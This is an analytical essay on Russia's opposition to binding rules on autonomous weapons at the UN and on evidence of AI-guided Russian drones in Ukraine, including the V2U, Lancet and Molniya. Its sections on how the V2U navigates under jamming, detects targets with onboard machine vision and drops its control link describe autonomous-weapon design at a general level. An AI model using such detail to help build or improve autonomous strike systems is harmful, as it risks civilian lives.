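Other explanations are economic and military. The Russian commentators Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko attribute the position partly to lobbying for the domestic arms industry, and add that most countries that make drones behave the same way. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian arms control specialist, has written that Russia should not economise on military AI because doing so might lead to a strategic defeat. Analysts also mention Russia's long borders, the cost of its soldiers and official doubts about the competence or loyalty of the lower ranks.

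Nadibaidze accepts that such interests matter but thinks they don't fully explain Russia's position. In her reading, Russian diplomats speak for a country that sees itself as a great power, entitled to an equal say and to freedom from interference. This would explain their anger at "politicised" definitions and their attachment to a forum where nobody can overrule them. Russia trails the United States and China in AI, so she reasons that if it acted only on its interests, it would favour some regulation to limit the leaders.

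Limits on autonomous weapons help a country that is behind in AI only if they bind the countries ahead of it, and the United States, which also opposes binding rules, could decline to accept a CCW protocol. Compliance would also be hard to check, since it would depend largely on software settings. Russia might therefore reasonably expect a treaty to harm it more than it harmed its rivals. Even if Russia is behind in AI research generally, it may hope to gain a good deal from cheap autonomous drones and so have little reason to give them up.

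The United States and Israel also oppose binding rules but don't share Russia's view of its place in the world, so great-power identity isn't needed to explain opposition to a treaty. It better explains how far Russia's opposition goes. By 2021 the United States and several allies were proposing a non-binding guide to good practice, and France and Germany were proposing a commitment to human control, while Russia considered even a code of conduct premature. Russia's interests could also explain this, since non-binding rules sometimes become law, but the quarrels over status and procedure fit Nadibaidze's account better.

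Nadibaidze's study interprets what Russian diplomats said, and she states that she is not arguing for a direct causal link between identity and policy. Diplomats defending a weapons programme would also have good reason to talk about sovereignty, so their speeches cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart. Russia's acceptance of limits in nuclear treaties with the United States fits both explanations, because those treaties recognised Russia as an equal and restrained its main rival.

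### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference was supposed to decide what would follow the GGE's work. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on new rules. Around 100 states supported binding rules, according to Farge's Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (Reuters, 2026), published on the conference's opening day, reported that all three objected because they considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

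On that first day, 16 November, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Russia had used much the same method in March 2022.

Magnus Løvold gives the fullest account of the bargaining in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The bargaining started from a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold writes that by Thursday evening the key passages were in square brackets, which usually mark text that states have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

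On Friday night the treaty's supporters made further concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced the protocol with an instrument that had binding and non-binding elements, then dropped the reference to binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

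Løvold's account of who objected to which words comes from a closed meeting and is partly hearsay, but news agencies confirm the main points. Farge reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, that diplomats spent hours overnight on a handful of words, and that the agreement leaves open whether any new measures will be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

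The United States shares responsibility for the result. Two months earlier, on the last day of the GGE's final session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that both countries' opposition had made agreement on international rules doubtful. Løvold describes both as chipping away at the text in September and again in November. Only Russia is reported to have refused the last few words, but this does not show that the United States would have accepted them, because it had no need to object while Russia was objecting.

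Before it refused the word "negotiate", Russia had insisted for years that the GGE's mandate cover only discussion, even when Germany, France and other states that did not support a sweeping ban were ready to negotiate. The final wording still goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for "elements" of an instrument. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the deal was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

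Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to pursue the issue outside the UN framework. Russia has called moving it to another forum "counterproductive", and would probably stay out of any resulting treaty, as it did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Nadibaidze argues that such a treaty could still have some effect on Russia by changing what other countries consider acceptable, which would make autonomous weapons harder to produce, sell and use.

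## What the war in Ukraine shows about Russian AI weapons

In March 2022, photographs appeared online of a Russian KUB-BLA drone that had crashed in Kyiv. The KUB-BLA is a small loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, a company linked to Kalashnikov. ZALA had advertised that it could recognize objects by class and type in real time, and some Western commentators took the wreck as a sign that Russia might have used an autonomous weapon. Others answered that the KUB-BLA could also fly to coordinates entered by an operator, and the photographs did not show which mode had been used. It was also unclear whether the Lancet, ZALA's better-known munition, was being used autonomously. In his 2024 paper for CNAS, Samuel Bendett still found it hard to establish how far Russian forces were using AI in combat.

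### How analysts check the claims

Bondar's April 2026 study of Russian drones draws on official documents, news reports and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some of them closed or semi-closed groups of engineers and volunteers who build equipment for the front. She also interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists on the Russian armed forces. Her information on hardware comes from an online database in which Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, lists foreign parts taken from Russian weapons.

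All of these sources have biases. Engineers on Telegram discuss faults that would not appear in a press release, but volunteer groups need money and official favour, so they have reason to oversell their designs. Wreckage is harder to fake than a post, but it comes mainly from drones that crashed or failed to explode, and the HUR decides which finds to publish. Ukraine wants tighter sanctions and more Western weapons, and evidence that Russian drones contain many American chips and can find targets by themselves strengthens its case for both. Soldiers know what kind of weapon hit them but can seldom tell from the ground whether a pilot or a computer was steering it.

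Ukrainian sources do not always exaggerate, though. The Russian company Kronshtadt said in 2021 that it was gradually adding autonomous features to its large Orion drone, but Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured Orions found none of the advanced onboard computers that such features usually need. When ZALA publicised a Lancet strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian technicians told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path in the video looked manually steered. Agreeing with the manufacturers would have made Russia's drones sound more dangerous, so the Ukrainians' doubts are somewhat more credible.

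The evidence now suggests that the Lancet does use AI, but only in a limited way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) says Russia first used machine vision in drones in mid to late 2023, on the Lancet-3. The software stores an image of the target and keeps steering the drone towards it, even if the target moves. It was unreliable at first. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

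A Lancet operator later described an aid called "Ira" that he could switch on for the final approach. Bondar connects it with IRRA, software that ZALA sells for inspecting energy infrastructure and finding fires, and infers that the military and civilian drones use the same AI. The similar name is weak evidence for that, but the operator's account fits the way Lancets usually work. A reconnaissance drone finds a target, people at a ground station select it, and the station sends coordinates and pictures to the munition. It remains unclear from this evidence whether the drone that crashed in Kyiv used any AI.

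Similar homing has since spread to much cheaper drones. Volunteers first built the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood, in garage workshops, and the state then paid for mass production. The first version reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. According to Bondar, all mass-produced Molniyas now have basic AI functions. In the simpler versions, an operator locks on to an object, and the drone then follows its contrast and movement without recognising what it is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and some 400 Lancets in September 2025.

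### How the V2U works

The V2U matters more to the debate over autonomous weapons because Ukraine says the drone's software can choose the target. John Hardie's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, in Long War Journal, summarises what the HUR published on 9 June 2025. The HUR had first spotted the drone at a public "Tanker Day" in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. The V2U takes off from a catapult and carries a warhead of about three kilograms. Most estimates of its range fall between 40 and 80 kilometres, and a petrol-powered version can reportedly fly more than 100.

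The V2U drone can keep to its route when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Before the flight, the crew load pictures of the terrain onto a solid-state drive. In flight, a camera films the ground, and the computer compares the footage with the stored pictures to work out where the drone is. A laser pointing downwards measures the drone's height and may also help it match the shape of the ground below. The computer is a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and machine vision.

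The same computer searches the camera image for targets. Bondar writes that it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for detecting objects. She says it picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". YOLOv5 normally gives each object it finds a category label, so this description is odd. The Institute for the Study of War also reports that the drone classifies its targets, and that no operator has to approve the strike. Even a correct label would not solve the legal problem, because software that recognises a van may not be able to tell whether soldiers or postal workers are using it.

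V2Us usually fly in groups of two to about six, with wings painted in different colours. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", reported that seven of them attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. By his account, they detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived. The HUR did not address whether the drones can coordinate. Hardie presumed that they could communicate over their mobile-network or Wi-Fi equipment. Bondar thinks their cameras may recognise the painted wings, but says this is an inference.

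Much of the public account of how V2Us behave comes from Beskrestnov, who has inspected recovered drones and works closely with the Ukrainian military. Hardie cites him for the estimate that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day in May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War gives the same figure in a passage that draws on an unnamed Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, very likely Beskrestnov. Bondar's study links to his Telegram channel. The three Western publications are therefore not three independent confirmations.

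### Could an operator control the V2U?

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, reported that an operator could fly the V2U strike drone manually, using video from its camera sent over a mobile phone network. Kohanets, in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, adds that manual control relied on a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. But in April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, partly because recovered V2Us lacked the parts needed for operator control.

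Bondar reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile network, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. She interprets this as a move to full autonomy, which would leave Ukrainian jammers with no control signal to block.

The timing weakens one of her main examples. She cites the attack by seven drones in May 2025 as a sign that V2Us can select targets and make decisions as a group, but the drones that Ukraine was recovering at about that time had modems, so an operator may have been watching the video and choosing the targets. Hardie was more careful about the same incident. He wrote that if the software did choose civilian targets, it may not have been able to distinguish them reliably from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate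 targets because Ukrainian troops often use them.

A missing modem is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call off the attack after launch, but it does not prove that the drone was fully autonomous. A cruise missile can also fly without a radio link to a place that a person chose beforehand. To show that software selected the target, investigators need the drone's program or behaviour that a pre-set route cannot explain.

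In September 2026, Beskrestnov, by then a technology adviser to President Zelensky, said that Russia had started enabling AI control in V2Us and new Molniyas "this year", according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Taken literally, this contradicts his reports from May 2025. He may have meant routine use rather than trials, since the 2025 flights were reportedly in test configurations.

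The Institute for the Study of War was more cautious than Bondar, mainly about scale. In June 2025 it judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale, though it repeated the reports that V2Us chose their own targets. It also used "AI" mostly for software that can make independent decisions and classed target lock-on as machine learning, which specialists usually count as a kind of AI. The assessment came before Ukraine recovered the V2Us without modems, so it can't be used against Bondar's reading of them. Its judgement about scale is also debatable if Beskrestnov's estimate is right, because at 30 a day Russia would launch about 900 V2Us a month, more than twice the reported number of Lancets in September 2025.

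### Training the software on combat data

Beskrestnov said in May 2025 that Russia was using these flights to train the drone's AI. A drone that destroys itself cannot bring back its recordings, so the mobile link may have been useful for sending video home as well as for control. If so, removing the modem made the V2U harder to jam but left its developers with less data. For the reconnaissance version, Russian engineers replaced the warhead with extra batteries and added a parachute so that the drone can land, which offers another way to collect data.

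Russian companies have also built tools for using such data. Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E system retrains the neural networks in military drones on images from the user's own aircraft, then loads the updated networks back onto the drones. The company developed it with a state aviation institute that keeps a database of training images. Bondar treats the system as evidence of what the company knows about computer vision, not as proof that units use it. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War considered data a weak point for Russia. Ukraine already had Delta, a system that gathers information from drones, satellites and ground sensors in one place, while Russia was trying to catch up.

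### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed public evidence of a Russian drone selecting a target concerns new Molniya drones rather than the V2U. On 6 July 2026, a drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. In August, Andrew Kramer of *The New York Times* reported that Ukrainian officials said an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

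Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the grounds for that conclusion. About six drones flew together and none transmitted a radio signal. The recovered drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Radio silence alone is not proof, because drones steered through a fibre-optic cable are also silent, but those carry a reel of cable, which the summary does not mention. Ukrainian experts also said they had read the unencrypted module from the drone that struck the city and found pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

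That code is much stronger evidence than a missing antenna, but only the Ukrainian side has described it. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, which verifies the hardware but not the software.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is typical of the headlines that followed. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), however, operators chose to send the drone to that particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to find propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of its target. The deaths therefore resulted from a decision to attack a petrol station in a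 city and from poor navigation. They are weak evidence of how well the software tells one object from another.

The draft definition of LAWS in the UN talks would probably still cover such a drone, as well as a V2U that works as Bondar describes. Russia's definition excludes munitions, so it would cover neither drone when it carries a warhead, however independently the drone chose its targets. The reconnaissance V2U is not a munition, so it would come closer to meeting Russia's definition than the armed version.

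### Where the parts come from

By January 2026 the HUR's database held more than 5,350 components from Russian weapons of all kinds. Among these, Bondar identified 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies accounted for about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 per cent of the total.

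Bondar's figures differ from the HUR's finding that most V2U parts are Chinese because the two counts measure different things. Kohanets lists a Chinese motor, satellite navigation module, servomotors, speed controllers and power supply parts, nearly all of which fall outside Bondar's three categories. The solid-state drive and rangefinder would presumably count as Chinese in her data too. The Jetson Orin counts as American, although it sits on a Chinese circuit board. Her figures also cover many types of drone, and she assigns each part to the country where its maker is headquartered, not to the country that produced or sold it.

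A part from an American company can therefore reach Russia through a Chinese dealer. Bondar calls China the main channel for restricted electronics, and Ukrainian authorities say about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons come through China. Nvidia told *The New York Times* that it doesn't sell the modules in Russia but can't track each one after resellers buy it. In August 2026 the HUR reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. According to The Insider, its markings showed it was made in March 2025, well after the West had restricted such exports.

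The figure of 705 overstates how much AI is in the drones because Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI software. She warns that the parts do not by themselves confirm autonomy. More than a fifth came from Swiss-based companies, and many of these are probably ordinary control chips, which keep a drone stable whether or not it has AI. The few Nvidia computers in the data are more informative. They came from a V2U, a Shahed-136 long-range attack drone and a ZALA reconnaissance drone. The database is good evidence that sanctions have not stopped the supply of these parts, but it cannot show how many of Russia's drones can find their own targets.

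### Do the casualty figures refute Russia's claim?

In a Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako contrasts Russia's claim that autonomy could spare civilians with the civilian casualties of the war. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in the previous year. He also cites UN and Human Rights Watch investigations that found Russian drone crews had carried out widespread, deliberate attacks on civilians.

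The figures show how much suffering these drones cause, but they cannot be used to test a claim about autonomy. People fly most short-range drones, and Mako writes that a human commander makes the final decision to attack. He does not separate drones with machine vision from those without it, or say how many casualties each side caused. The 120 per cent rise in civilian casualties from 2024 may also reflect more drones in use rather than more harm per drone.

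Mako's evidence narrows Russia's argument about human error, because a crew that hunts civilians on purpose is not making a mistake. Better recognition software could help such a crew find civilians. The same evidence also complicates the case for human control, since a person was watching and deciding in many of these attacks.

A fair test would compare civilian harm per attack with and without automatic target selection, against similar targets in similar places. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia are far too few for such a comparison, and the report from Velykyi Burluk does not establish whether a person or software chose the targets. Analysts would need launch records, video and the software settings for each flight. Russia makes the claim and is best placed to publish this evidence.
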